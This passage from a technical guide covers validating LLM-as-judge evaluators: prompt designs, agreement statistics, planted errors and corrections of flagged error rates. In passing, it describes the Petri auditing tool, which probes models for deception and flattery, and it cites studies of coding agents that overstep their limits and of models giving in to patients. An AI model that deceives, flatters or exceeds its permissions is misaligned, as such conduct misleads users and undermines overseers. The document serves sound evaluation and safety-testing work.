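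This test was easier than reference-free judging because the model saw a correct answer for every task and examined only outputs that had already scored badly. When the researchers included correct outputs in early trials, models tended to invent problems with them. When they asked for several problems per output, GPT-4o tended to list three every time. Human confirmation is therefore even more important when there are no reference answers.

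Yehudai, Eden and colleagues (2025), in *CLEAR*, describe a similar tool from IBM that works without reference answers. It shows how often each issue occurs and links to the outputs that have it. Some groups of issues, such as "Lacks completeness and necessary details", are too vague to use as criteria, so the evaluator has to read the examples to find out what was missing.

A short list of error categories can also hide rare errors. The grouping prompt in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) limits the number of categories, forbids one called "Other" and lets the model ignore ambiguous cases. That makes sense for a chart of common failures, but a single leaked salary could be left out. The evaluator should keep a separate list of confirmed complaints that fit no category.

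### Three ways to combine the prompts

A judge can also use the general search and the criteria together on the same output. The main choice is whether the judge sees the criteria while it searches.

| Design | Calls per output | Possible influence |
|---|---|---|
| Separate calls, with pooled findings | Two or more | None between the calls |
| General search, then criteria in a second message | Two, in one conversation | The search may affect the answers to the criteria |
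| One prompt with an "anything else?" question | One | The criteria may affect the search |

Running the general and task-specific prompts in separate calls keeps the general search independent of the task-specific criteria, but the judge has to read the output and its source at least twice. If each criterion has its own call, as in Rao and Callison-Burch's software, *N* judges and *M* criteria require *N* × *M* calls, plus the calls for the general search. Someone also has to merge duplicate complaints, and the combined list contains the false alarms from both prompts.

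Showing the judge the task-specific criteria only after its general search keeps them from influencing that search. The criteria must arrive in a later message, because a judge that receives everything in one prompt has already read them when it starts searching. However, a judge that has just called a summary excellent may answer the specific questions too generously. Psychologists call this the halo effect in people, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) points to related effects in LLM judges.

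The single prompt costs the least to run, but its criteria may narrow what the judge looks for, as hints may have done for the COBOL judges. The judge may also force an unexpected error into an existing category, as it did with the cart errors filed under "brand voice". Dubois and colleagues say an "other" category can sometimes reveal new problems, but judges may hardly use it. In *CocoaBench* (2026), a judge assigned failed agent runs to categories and could write in a new one, but did so in fewer than 0.5% of runs. The existing categories may have covered nearly every failure, but the judge was also instructed to use any category that matched even partly.

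*CLEAR* roughly compares a general prompt with one that lists issues but invites others. On questions answered from retrieved documents, the prompt with listed issues revealed more unsupported statements, while the general prompt revealed more new kinds of problem, such as answers that ended abruptly. Yehudai and colleagues compared the issues found with each prompt without checking how many were real, and some differences may be noise between runs.

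Nobody seems to have compared all three designs using the same judge and outputs. For the sample in step 1, separate calls are probably worth the small extra cost. An "anything else?" question adds little to the cost of the prompt that runs on every output, and it is worth including if an answer that reports a serious problem can change the verdict or send the output to a person.

### Comparing equal numbers of calls

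Adding a call with a task-specific prompt to one with a general prompt may find more errors simply because the judge checks the output twice. A fair test compares this pair of calls with two calls that both use the general prompt, and reports the combined false alarms for each pair.

Adding a task-specific call to a general one can catch more errors than adding a second general call, even if the specific call finds fewer errors by itself. Suppose a general call finds 50 of 100 errors. A second general call also finds 50, but 40 are the same, so the two find 60 in total. A specific call finds only 40, but 20 of them are new, so it and the first general call find 70 in total.

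The gain from repeating a call varies widely. In Dong's *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a model reviewed 110 faulty programs that had passed the tests available to it. It flagged 10.7% of them in one reading and 30.0% in at least one of eight. Over eight readings, it also flagged 16.0% of correct programs. Someone who compared a task-specific call with only one general reading could have credited the task-specific prompt with much of the gain from repetition.

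Repeating a review helped less in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (Farrag, 2026). Farrag planted nine defects in each of 47 software designs, and a model reviewed each design three times with a prompt that listed the kinds of defect to look for. One review found an average of 75% of the defects and three pooled reviews found 81%, not counting defects that contradicted an earlier conversation the reviewer could not see. Pooling also raised the number of findings per design from 23 to about 69. Of the 141 decisions that Farrag had removed from the designs, all three reviews flagged 79 as missing and none flagged 43, so another identical review would add little.

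Farrag also ran the reviewer three times without the list of defect kinds. The list made almost no difference to how often a single review found missing decisions, which was 62.4% of the time with the list and 62.9% without it. For defects visible in the document, the rates were 88.4% with the list and 84.4% without it. Giving the reviewer the earlier conversation along with the list raised detection of missing decisions to 94.8%, so the reviewer had missed them mainly because it lacked information.

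These results cannot show which pair of calls is better, because Farrag did not pool a general review with a specific one. Someone may be able to do so with the released detection data. But the list covered every kind of planted defect, so even that comparison would not show how well each pair detects kinds of errors that weren't on the list.

When Lail and Markham compared eight scores from each prompt, the sentence they had added still helped, but they did not test a mixture of the two prompts. Eight calls to a smaller model with task-specific criteria were as accurate as eight calls to the full-size model without them, and cost about a quarter as much.

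In other results from Dong, fixed checks and open reading each caught faults that the other missed. Rules written from a dataset's documentation flagged 92 of 140 faulty items, a model auditor flagged 65, and the two together flagged 112. The rules flagged no clean items, while the auditor flagged 2.9% of them. In another test, a program that checked whether the numbers in a report matched their sources caught all 49 reports with mismatches but none of the 25 in which the sources contained the same wrong result. The model auditor flagged 23 of those 25. The fixed checks were computer code, so criteria applied by a language model would probably raise more false alarms. Dong's results do not show whether a second reading by the auditor would have added as much as the rules did.

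Merging findings can lose some of them. Farrag tested a Google tool that reviews a design in five stages and combines the results in one report. The final report contained 44.9% of the planted defects, while the stage reports and final report together contained 52.0%. Some of the difference may come from chance matches, because the combined reports also matched more of the invented defects that Farrag used as a control. Still, an evaluator who merges the findings from two calls should keep the originals.

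### How an auditing tool divides the work

Petri is an open-source tool that tests AI models for behaviour such as deception and flattery. Anthropic developed the original version, and Meridian Labs now maintains the tool with the UK AI Security Institute. An auditor model talks to the model under test, often playing a user in an invented situation. A judge model then reads the transcript.

Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists 38 built-in dimensions, each scored from 1 to 10. Some are narrow, such as unprompted flattery, and others are broad, such as doing anything "concerning". An earlier list in Safety Research's *Scorer* also had a broad dimension, for behaviour that deserves attention "for any reason". A broad dimension lets an unexpected problem affect a score, but the score alone does not identify the problem.

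According to Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results*, the judge also summarises the conversation, justifies every score above 1 and lists interesting moments, each linked to a particular message. The list can include moments that no dimension covers.

The earlier version of Petri used the single-prompt design. The judge's prompt contained the descriptions of all the dimensions, according to Safety Research's *Scorers*, and the same judge wrote the scores and the open notes. The dimensions could therefore have influenced what the judge mentioned in its notes. The documentation reports no test of this. A researcher who wanted a search independent of the dimensions could run a general prompt on some of the saved transcripts.

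If the researcher finds a new behaviour in the notes, they can write a dimension for it. Safety Research advises reading a sample of transcripts to check that the judge applies new dimensions as intended. For measuring one behaviour repeatedly, Meridian Labs recommends Petri Bloom, a companion tool that generates scenarios for that behaviour.

Meridian Labs also warns against changing the dimensions partway through a comparison, and recommends scoring every model again with the new version if they do change. Petri can rescore saved transcripts without repeating the conversations. The company with the meeting summaries should run the new prompt on last month's summaries before comparing the two months, because adding question 4 could lower the pass rate even if the summaries are no worse.

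## Testing a judge against human labels and planted errors

More summaries fail when the company adds question 4 to its meeting prompt, but this does not show whether the new verdicts are right. To check them, the evaluator needs outputs whose faults are known independently of the judge. People can label the faults in real outputs, or the evaluator can plant faults in good ones.

### Agreement with human labels

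Suppose people label 100 outputs and find 90 of them sound. A judge that passes everything agrees with them on 90% of the outputs, although it has not found a single fault. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (*P*<sub>o</sub> − *P*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *P*<sub>e</sub>)

*P*<sub>o</sub> is the share of outputs on which the judge and the people agree. *P*<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree if each gave verdicts at their usual rates without looking at the outputs. In the example, people pass 90% and the judge passes 100%, so *P*<sub>e</sub> is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. *P*<sub>o</sub> is also 0.9, so kappa is zero.

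Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the human labels on 84.9% of MT-Bench items, but its kappa was only 0.51.

Kappa also depends on how common faults are. The hypothetical judge in the first section flags 80% of faulty outputs and 10% of sound ones. Its kappa is 0.39 if 5% of outputs are faulty and 0.70 if half are, although those two rates stay the same. When faults are very rare, a few disagreements can push kappa below zero. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of coding agents that overstep their limits, Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.85 for violations involving file reading and −0.01 for changes to the system environment, which agents rarely made. An evaluator should therefore report sensitivity and the false-alarm rate alongside kappa.

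A high kappa on one label can hide a problem with another. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tests whether models give in to patients in simulated emergency-care conversations. A panel of three judges agreed almost perfectly with each of two clinicians on whether a model had given in, with kappas of 0.96 and 0.94. But the panel's majority verdict was never "avoidance", a label the clinicians gave to 5% and 11% of the 95 conversations.

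### Planted errors

With a planted error, the evaluator knows what is wrong and where. The judge should receive the altered output and the original in separate calls, as in *Time to REFLECT*, because a judge that flags both outputs has not detected the error.

*EngTrace* (2025) applies this rule to single steps in engineering solutions. The researchers planted 60 wrong digits and 60 conceptual mistakes, such as a misstated formula, and counted a catch only if the judge flagged the altered step and not the original. None of the four judges labelled more than about a third of the conceptual mistakes as errors. Also counting the label "Other" raised the best result to 33 of 60, so some judges apparently detected a problem but had no suitable category for it.

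Each edit also needs checking to make sure it introduces an error. For their medical answers, Farrow and colleagues had a model confirm that the error was of the intended type, could plausibly change the patient's care, and fit grammatically into the answer.

How hard a planted error is to find depends on which model plants it. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had seven judges choose between a correct answer and one with an error planted by GPT-4o. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 planted new errors in 200 of the same items, the judges' accuracy fell by an average of 17.8 points, and by 40 points for one judge on invented facts, even though a model had rated the two sets of errors about equally subtle. The judges' ranking hardly changed for most types of error, but it did change for omissions. A planted-error test is therefore better for comparing two judges or prompts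 than for predicting how many real errors either will catch.

The other weakness is that people and models can plant only errors they have thought of. The evaluator can still test errors that the prompt's author did not think of by having one person write the criteria and another, who has not seen them, plant the errors. Afterwards, they sort the errors by whether a criterion covers them. Running the general and task-specific prompts on all the outputs then gives the four sensitivities needed to calculate the break-even share, along with both false-alarm rates.

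An easier version removes one criterion at a time and requires no new errors. Without question 1, a missing action item becomes an unanticipated error, and the evaluator can see whether the judge still reports it. The result may overstate the judge's ability to catch unanticipated errors, because question 2 asks about the owners of action items and so still draws attention to them.

### Findings that match no label

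People can find errors that nobody predicted by reading real outputs without a checklist and recording anything wrong. They will miss some errors, as people did in the study by Saunders and colleagues, so if a general critic reports a problem that nobody labelled, the critic may be wrong or the labels may be incomplete.

*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) gives an example in which models answered questions using source passages. The researchers tried to make the models repeat a particular false claim. Some answers avoided that claim but apparently contained a different error, and a judge that flagged one of them appeared to have raised a false alarm.

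People therefore have to decide whether each unmatched finding is real. This adjudication gives the critic's precision. To approximate sensitivity, the evaluator pools the confirmed errors from several judges and human reviewers, removes duplicates and measures what share the critic found.

Suppose people have labelled 32 errors in a set of meeting summaries, and a general critic reports 50 problems.

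| | Number |
|---|---|
| Critic's findings that match a labelled error | 20 |
| Unmatched findings that reviewers confirm | 10 |
| Unmatched findings that reviewers reject | 20 |
| Further confirmed errors that only other judges or reviewers found | 18 |

Measured against the labels alone, the critic's precision would be 20/50, or 40%. Adjudication raises it to 30/50, or 60%. The pool contains 32 + 10 + 18 = 60 errors, so the critic's sensitivity is 30/60, or 50%. Without the 18 errors from other sources, sensitivity would appear to be 30/42, or 71%.

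Fifty percent is probably still too high, because the pool leaves out errors that everyone missed. Estimating how many there are requires further assumptions. For a fair comparison, the reviewers should not know which judge or person reported a problem, and they should also check the task-specific judge's unmatched findings. If the evaluator tests another judge later, reviewers should check its new findings in the same way.

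A model can do some of the matching. In *ProReviewer*, a small model checked whether a paper review had identified the planted error, and its results agreed fairly well with people's judgments (a kappa of 0.73). About 12% of the matches it accepted were wrong, typically because the review criticised something related without identifying the error. Removing these matches would lower the system's detection rate from 27% to about 24%, not counting any correct matches that the model had rejected.

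### Naming the right fault

A judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges could tell when a chatbot's answer to a patient left out important medical information. When the judge and the clinicians both considered an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing only 24.6% of the time. In one case, the clinician noted a missing warning about weights that could fall on the patient's abdomen, while the judge flagged a missing warning about conditions such as pre-eclampsia. Both omissions may have been real, but a developer who fixed only the one the judge flagged would leave the other in place.

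The verdicts were poor. On one dataset, 34% of the answers were incomplete. GPT-5 Mini with a five-point rubric flagged 93% of these, but only 35% of its flags were correct, barely more than the 34% expected from flagging answers at random.

Li and colleagues score the judge's explanation as well as its verdict. A correct choice counts as explained only if the judge names the planted error. Naming a different error or remarking generally that one answer is more accurate does not count. Of 700 correct choices they sampled, 622 (89%) counted as explained.

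Reporting well-explained correct choices as a share of all items is safer, because a judge that is rarely right may still explain its few correct choices well. On 245 hard items, each of which at least one judge had got wrong, GPT-4o mini gave good explanations for 75% of its correct choices and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 86%. They chose correctly and explained the choice well on 20% and 77% of all the hard items, respectively. The percentages for explanations are rough because they come from small samples, and GPT-4o mini's 75% has a margin of error from 25% to 100%.

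A model scored these explanations too. It agreed with a person on 110 of 120 and rejected the other ten, which the person accepted, so the scores may be slightly low. But the person could see the model's decisions, which may have increased the agreement.

If a test concerns one planted error, it makes sense to reject every explanation that names a different error. When the test is of a general critic, the reviewers should check any other error it names, because that error may be real.

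A judge can give the wrong verdict even when its explanation is right. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, describe a criterion that a response meets only if it asks the user no follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 explained that a response did ask such questions and should therefore fail, but then marked the criterion as met.

### Accuracy on single criteria

If a prompt has several criteria, the evaluator can test the judge on each one. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,486 cases, each with an instruction, a real model's response and one criterion that the response meets or fails. The table shows balanced accuracy for the four judges tested on both the easy and the hard parts.

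| Judge | Easy cases | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 63.9% |
| o3-mini | 87.2% | 70.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.6% | 75.9% |

On the hard cases, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (55.7%) were only slightly better than guessing. Gemini 3 Pro reached 83.0% and o3 84.8%.

Most of the labels came from other models. Four models judged each case's criterion separately, and if they all agreed, the case was classed as easy. If they disagreed, two more models reviewed their reasoning, and the case was classed as hard if those two agreed. People checked 160 of the labels and agreed with 85% of them, so small differences between the best judges mean little. One of the two reviewing models was o3, which may partly explain its top score.

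With GPT-4.1, separate calls for each criterion again did better than one call for all of them, with a balanced accuracy of 82.2% against 70.4%. Accuracy also varied with the kind of requirement. GPT-4o judged 79.0% of criteria about style and tone correctly, but only 61.3% of those about ordering.

In *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), people wrote 2,593 criteria for 101 research questions, and nine experts marked reports by three AI systems. Three judges then marked the same reports. The researchers measured the judges' agreement with the experts using macro F1, which combines precision and sensitivity for each grade and averages the results.

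The judges scored between 0.72 and 0.76 with two grades, met and not met. Adding a third grade for partly met criteria lowered the scores to between 0.53 and 0.57. Some of that drop is expected, because three grades are harder to match by chance than two, but the third grade still gives an evaluator more disagreements to resolve.

Including short examples in the criteria raised two-grade scores by 1 to 3 points, but having a model expand the criteria with extra qualifiers and examples lowered them by about 20. Han and Kim saw no such drop when they had a model rewrite rubrics and told it not to add new requirements, so the extra content may do more harm than the rewording.

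### Why agreement among judges is weak evidence

Human labels are expensive, so an evaluator might ask several judges instead and trust the verdicts they share. Pan, Lin and colleagues had people label 506 difficult cases before building their benchmark. Four strong judges were right 96.6% of the time when they were unanimous, but when they disagreed, the majority was right only 69.5% of the time. The first figure may be too high because the researchers chose the four judges partly for their results on these same cases.

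Judges can also agree because they share a misunderstanding. Han and Kim tested whether making judges agree more would bring their judgments closer to people's. Five judges from three companies applied existing rubrics, and a model rewrote the clauses they disagreed on most. As a control, it rewrote the same number of other clauses.

On news summaries, rewriting the disputed clauses raised agreement among the judges (Krippendorff's alpha) from 0.577 to 0.646 but did not detectably change their agreement with expert ratings. Rewriting the control clauses barely changed agreement among the judges. On medical conversations and chatbot dialogues, rewriting the disputed clauses had no clear effect on either kind of agreement.

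Han and Kim explain that disagreement among judges can show where a clause is ambiguous but not which reading the experts had in mind. In the meeting prompt, judges might disagree about whether "we should look into cheaper venues" is an action item. Rewriting the question could make them all say yes even if the manager would say no. The evaluator can use judges to find the ambiguity, but somebody has to ask the manager which reading is right.

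Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, measured how far consensus can differ from human opinion. Three people and five judges rated 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. The table shows the average correlation between pairs of raters.

| Quality rated | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
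| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On the first two qualities, the judges agreed with each other about as much as people agreed with each other, but they agreed much less with people. On task quality, which concerns requirements that raters can check, the judges' agreement with people reached 88% of the agreement between two people, and averaging two judges was enough to match a single person. On the other two qualities, all five judges together still fell short of a single person, and the trend suggests that adding more judges like them would not close the gap.

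Only one of the three qualities was checkable, so the study cannot show that checkability made the difference. But its result is consistent with the high accuracy of unanimous verdicts on the instruction-following criteria in *RUBRICEVAL*. For the meeting prompt, agreement among judges would probably be better evidence about whether a deadline is present than about whether the tone is right.

The study also shows how an unfair comparison can make a judge look better than it is. Comparing each judge with the average of the three people's ratings, instead of with one person at a time, would raise its correlation on task quality from 0.418 to 0.519. That is higher than the 0.474 correlation between two people, but only because an average contains less noise than one person's ratings.

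### A control that hides the output

A judge's verdicts may depend more on the wording of the criterion than on the output. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* tests for this by training a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the criterion alone. Qwen2.5-7B judged four models' answers to medical questions using about 43,000 criteria from HealthBench. The classifier's balanced accuracy on verdicts it had not been trained on was 80% to 88%, depending on which model had written the answers, compared with 50% for guessing.

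This does not prove that the judge ignored the answers, because some requirements are harder to meet than others. An evaluator could check by training the same classifier on human verdicts. If it predicts those verdicts equally well, difficulty is the more likely explanation.

The classifier is also a useful baseline. If it matches human labels 80% of the time without reading the output, a judge that matches them 82% of the time adds very little.

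Changing the output is a more direct test. For 493 criteria, another small model wrote one answer intended to meet the criterion and one intended to violate it. Qwen passed the first and failed the second in 37.7% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from coin tosses. It gave both answers the same verdict in 44% of pairs and reversed the correct verdicts in 18%. The researchers inspected the pairs, but some answers may still not have met or violated the criterion as intended. Qwen, with 7 billion parameters, is also a very weak judge by current standards, so these results are limited evidence of how well today's best models would do. Evaluators can easily repeat the test with the judge they plan to use.

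### What a validation report should contain

Overall accuracy is not enough to choose a judge. Li and colleagues built a harder test of 139 pairs by adding a minor flaw to each correct answer and some true statements to each faulty one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall accuracy (76%) but chose correctly in only 37% of the pairs where the planted error was an omission. Llama 3.3 70B scored 68% overall and 57% on omissions. An evaluator worried about missing action items might prefer Llama, although the test had only 30 omissions and the margins of error overlap.

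Each type of error therefore needs enough examples to estimate how often the judge catches it. If a judge catches 8 of 10 leaks, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from about 45% to 97%. If it catches 80 of 100, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%. Severity matters too, and *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) counts misses separately for the errors that could do the most harm.

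At a minimum, a validation report should contain:

1. The judge model and version, the full prompt, everything else the judge saw, the number of calls and the rule that produces the verdict.
2. The source of the outputs, who labelled them or planted the errors, how often people agreed with each other, and whether anyone used the same outputs to write the prompt.
3. The numbers of faulty outputs that the judge flagged and missed, and of sound outputs that it flagged and passed. Readers can calculate sensitivity, the false-alarm rate, precision and kappa from these four numbers.
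4. Sensitivity for each type of error and level of severity, with the number of errors behind each figure.
5. The share of all errors for which the judge named the right fault, and who checked its explanations.
6. The results of adjudicating findings that matched no label, and a list of the judges and people who contributed to the pool.
7. Separate results for errors that no criterion in the prompt covers, next to a general prompt's results on the same outputs.

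## Estimating true error rates from an imperfect judge

The share of outputs that a judge flags usually differs from the share that are faulty. In the hypothetical set of 1,000 outputs from the first section, the judge flagged 135, but only 50 were faulty. An evaluator who knows the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate can estimate the faulty share from the flagged share.

### Correcting the flagged rate

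Let θ be the share of outputs that are faulty, and let *p* now stand for the share that the judge flags. The judge flags a share *s* of the faulty outputs and a share *f* of the sound ones, so

*p* = *s*θ + *f*(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (*p* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the example, *p* is 0.135, *s* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.1, so θ is 0.035/0.7, or 5%.

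The uncorrected rate can be too high or too low, depending on how many outputs are faulty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the fault rate at which false alarms and misses cancel out. For this judge, that rate is one third. If fewer than a third of outputs are faulty, false alarms outnumber misses and the uncorrected rate is too high; if more than a third are faulty, it is too low.

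The flagged rate also understates improvement. If the faulty share fell from 5% to 3%, a 40% reduction, the flagged rate would fall only from 13.5% to 12.1%, a reduction of about 10%.

### When the sensitivity is wrong

Suppose the evaluator measured the 80% sensitivity on errors that the criteria anticipate. If unanticipated errors make up 43% of all errors in real outputs and the judge catches only 10% of them, its overall sensitivity is about 50%. The same flagged rate then implies that 0.035/0.4, or 8.75%, of outputs are faulty, which is about 88 in the 1,000 instead of 50. The evaluator could not detect this difference from the judge's verdicts.

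Sensitivity can also fall after the evaluator has measured it. In an earlier example, a task-specific prompt caught 59 of 100 errors, and developers then removed the causes of all 59. Most of the 41 remaining errors were unanticipated, so the judge's sensitivity fell to about 34%. If 41 of 1,000 outputs each contain one of these errors, and the false-alarm rate is still 10%, the judge now flags about 11% of outputs. An evaluator who still uses the old sensitivity of 59% would estimate that 2% of outputs are faulty, when 4.1% are.

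*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that evaluators cannot, in general, apply a judge's error rates on one agent to another. These rates can change between versions of the same agent, according to *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026). Evaluators should therefore label new outputs after any large change to the system.

The labels can also be wrong. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* labeled software patches by running tests. GPT-5.5 then reviewed some of the patches on which the judges and the tests disagreed, without seeing either result. It disputed the label for 41 of 175 patches that had failed the tests and 86 of 175 that had passed. GPT-5.5 may share the judges' mistakes, and labels are probably more reliable where judges and tests agree. But when a faulty output is mislabeled as sound, a judge that correctly flags it is recorded as raising a false alarm.

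### When the judge flags nothing

A lack of flags is evidence of few faults only if the judge would have flagged faults that were present. Suppose a judge flags none of 100 outputs. Its long-run flagged rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%, so up to about 4% of outputs could be faulty if its sensitivity is 80%, and all of them could be if its sensitivity is 3%.

If the judge never flags anything, *s* and *f* are both zero and the formula becomes 0/0. The ordering agent's release gate flagged nothing in one batch, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that no correction can recover the true error rate from verdicts like these.

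The estimated error rate is imprecise when the judge flags faulty and sound outputs almost equally often, because the formula divides by the difference between those two rates. If the judge flags 24% of faulty outputs (*s* = 0.24) and 10% of sound ones (*f* = 0.10), dividing by 0.14 multiplies any sampling error in the overall flagged rate by about seven. The formula can also give a negative estimate, for instance when the judge flags 9% of all outputs and its measured false-alarm rate is 10%.

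### How uncertain the corrected rate is

Evaluators estimate *s* and *f* from outputs that people have labelled. Suppose people label a random 200 outputs in addition to the 1,000 and find that 10 are faulty. The judge flags 8 of those 10 and 19 of the 190 sound ones. This gives the same 80% and 10% as before, but both figures are now uncertain. The formula that Lee and colleagues use for the variance of the corrected rate combines three sources of uncertainty:

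[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + θ²*s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / (*s* − *f*)²

Here *n* is the number of outputs with only a judge's verdict (1,000), and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of labelled sound outputs (190) and labelled faulty outputs (10). The estimate is 5% with a 95% margin of error of 6.8 percentage points, so the true share could be from zero to about 12%.

Almost three quarters of the variance comes from the false-alarm rate, because most outputs are sound. Running the judge on more outputs would hardly help, since the margin would still be 6.1 points even with unlimited verdicts.

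Labelling 100 faulty and 100 sound outputs would measure sensitivity better but widen the margin for the faulty share to 8.6 points. The best split of 200 labels here is about 187 sound outputs and 13 faulty ones. Lee and colleagues recommend using a small labelled pilot sample to choose the split.

The 200 labels alone give 5% with a margin of only 3 points, so using the judge made the estimate worse. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.2% for the corrected rate to beat the labels alone in this example. Lee and colleagues show that even in the most favourable case, where half the outputs are faulty and the judge is equally accurate on both kinds, the judge has to be right at least 85% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, but GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval.

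### Starting from the labels

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the Rogan-Gladen correction with methods that use the labels more directly. One of these, prediction-powered inference (PPI), measures how much the judge overstates the faulty share on the labelled outputs and subtracts that amount from the judge's figure for the other outputs. In the example, the judge flags 27 of the 200 labelled outputs (13.5%) and people find 10 faulty (5%), so the judge overstates by 8.5 points. The judge also flags 13.5% of the other outputs, and subtracting 8.5 points gives an estimate of 5%.

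A refinement called PPI++ starts from the error rate in the labelled sample and uses the judge only to adjust it. If the judge flags a larger share of the unlabelled outputs than of the labelled ones, the labelled sample probably contained too few faulty outputs by chance, so the estimate goes up. In this example, the best adjustment is about 24% of the gap between the two flag rates. If the judge had flagged 15.5% of the unlabelled outputs instead of 13.5%, the estimate would be about half a percentage point higher.

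The published variance formulas give these 95% margins for the example. They are rough because the sample contains only ten faulty outputs.

| Method | Estimated faulty share |
|---|---|
| 200 labels alone | 5% ± 3.0 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 5% ± 6.8 points |
| PPI | 5% ± 4.8 points |
| PPI++ | 5% ± 2.8 points |

With PPI++, the 1,000 judge verdicts are worth about 40 extra labels. Unlimited verdicts would be worth about 50, or about 340 if the judge's false-alarm rate were 1% instead of 10%, so improving the judge helps much more than collecting more verdicts.

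Chen and colleagues also tried the methods on real votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair. They treated a random tenth of the votes as labels and used GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. The average 90% interval for a model's win rate was 76 to 96 points wide with the Rogan-Gladen correction and 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++. But the standard formula gives intervals of about 24 to 26 points from that many labels alone, so these judges seem to have added nothing. In several cases the judges were only slightly better than guessing.

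These methods assume that the labels are correct and the labelled outputs are a random sample of the pool being evaluated. Suppose the evaluator adds planted errors until half the labelled outputs are faulty. The judge would flag 45% of them, so it would appear to understate the faulty share by 5 points. PPI would add those 5 points to the judge's rate for the pool and estimate 18.5% instead of the true 5%.

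The Rogan-Gladen correction would still give 5%, because it measures *s* and *f* separately. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason, but they assume that the judge treats faulty outputs the same way in both sets. The correction fails too if the planted errors are all anticipated and the real ones are not.

### Limiting the judge's plausible error rates

When there are few labels, *s* and *f* can take implausible values by chance. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) restricts each rate to a 75% credible interval, a range calculated from the labels that has a 75% probability of containing the true value. In the example, these intervals are about 60% to 88% for sensitivity and 8% to 13% for false alarms. The method then finds the faulty share, sensitivity and false-alarm rate that best explain all the labels and verdicts together,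 while keeping the last two within their intervals.

On real data, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. A version that estimates the rates separately for verdicts at different confidence levels reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

The method assumes random samples from the same system and correct human labels. Its estimate will be somewhat biased if the judge's true sensitivity or false-alarm rate lies outside its range, which will happen fairly often with 75% intervals. Shen and colleagues show that more data does not remove this bias in a simplified version with fixed values for both rates. When 5% of outputs are faulty, a one-percentage-point error in the false-alarm rate shifts the estimate 19 times as much as the same error in sensitivity.

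### Testing whether the error rate is low enough

Sometimes an evaluator only needs to know whether the faulty share is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts that limit into a limit on the flagged rate. Suppose a company will release its summariser only if fewer than 10% of summaries are faulty. If exactly 10% were faulty, the judge in the example would flag 17%, so the company needs a flagged rate clearly below 17%.

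Suppose the test may wrongly approve a bad system about 5% of the time. If the company knew *s* and *f* exactly, the cutoff for the flagged rate would be 15.0%, and the summariser would pass with its observed 13.5%. But *s* and *f* are estimated from only 200 labels, which lowers the cutoff to 12.7%, so the summariser fails. It would still pass a test based on the labels alone, because people found 5% of the labelled outputs faulty and the cutoff for 200 labels is about 6.5%.

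Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when using the judge makes the test more powerful than using the labels alone, and the judge in this example does not meet it. In their experiments, tests based on PPI usually approved more of the systems that deserved approval than their own test did. Feng and colleagues accept this loss because measuring *s* and *f* separately shows what is wrong with the judge.

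The test assumes that *s* is greater than *f*, that both sets of outputs are random samples from the same system, and that the labels are correct. The evaluator must also choose the judge using separate data. The 5% limit on wrong approvals is approximate and may not hold when there are very few labels or failures.

### Estimating the errors nobody found

All these methods treat an output as sound if people found nothing wrong with it. Capture-recapture estimates how many errors everyone missed. Biologists use it to estimate the size of an animal population by tagging one catch, releasing it and seeing how many tagged animals are in the next.

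Suppose one search finds 30 real errors and another finds 40, with 20 in common. The second search found 20 of the first search's 30, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all errors, there are 60 in total. Together the searches found 50 different errors, so about 10 remain unseen. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) credits the mathematician George Pólya with applying this method to two proofreaders. If they find *a* and *b* errors, with *c* in common, the estimated total is *ab*/*c*.

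The estimate also corrects each search's sensitivity. The first search's sensitivity falls from 60% of the 50 known errors to 50% of the estimated 60 errors, and the second's falls from 80% to 67%.

For small counts, statisticians prefer Chapman's version:

(*a* + 1)(*b* + 1)/(*c* + 1) − 1

*What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) gives its variance as

(*a* + 1)(*b* + 1)(*a* − *c*)(*b* − *c*) / [(*c* + 1)²(*c* + 2)]

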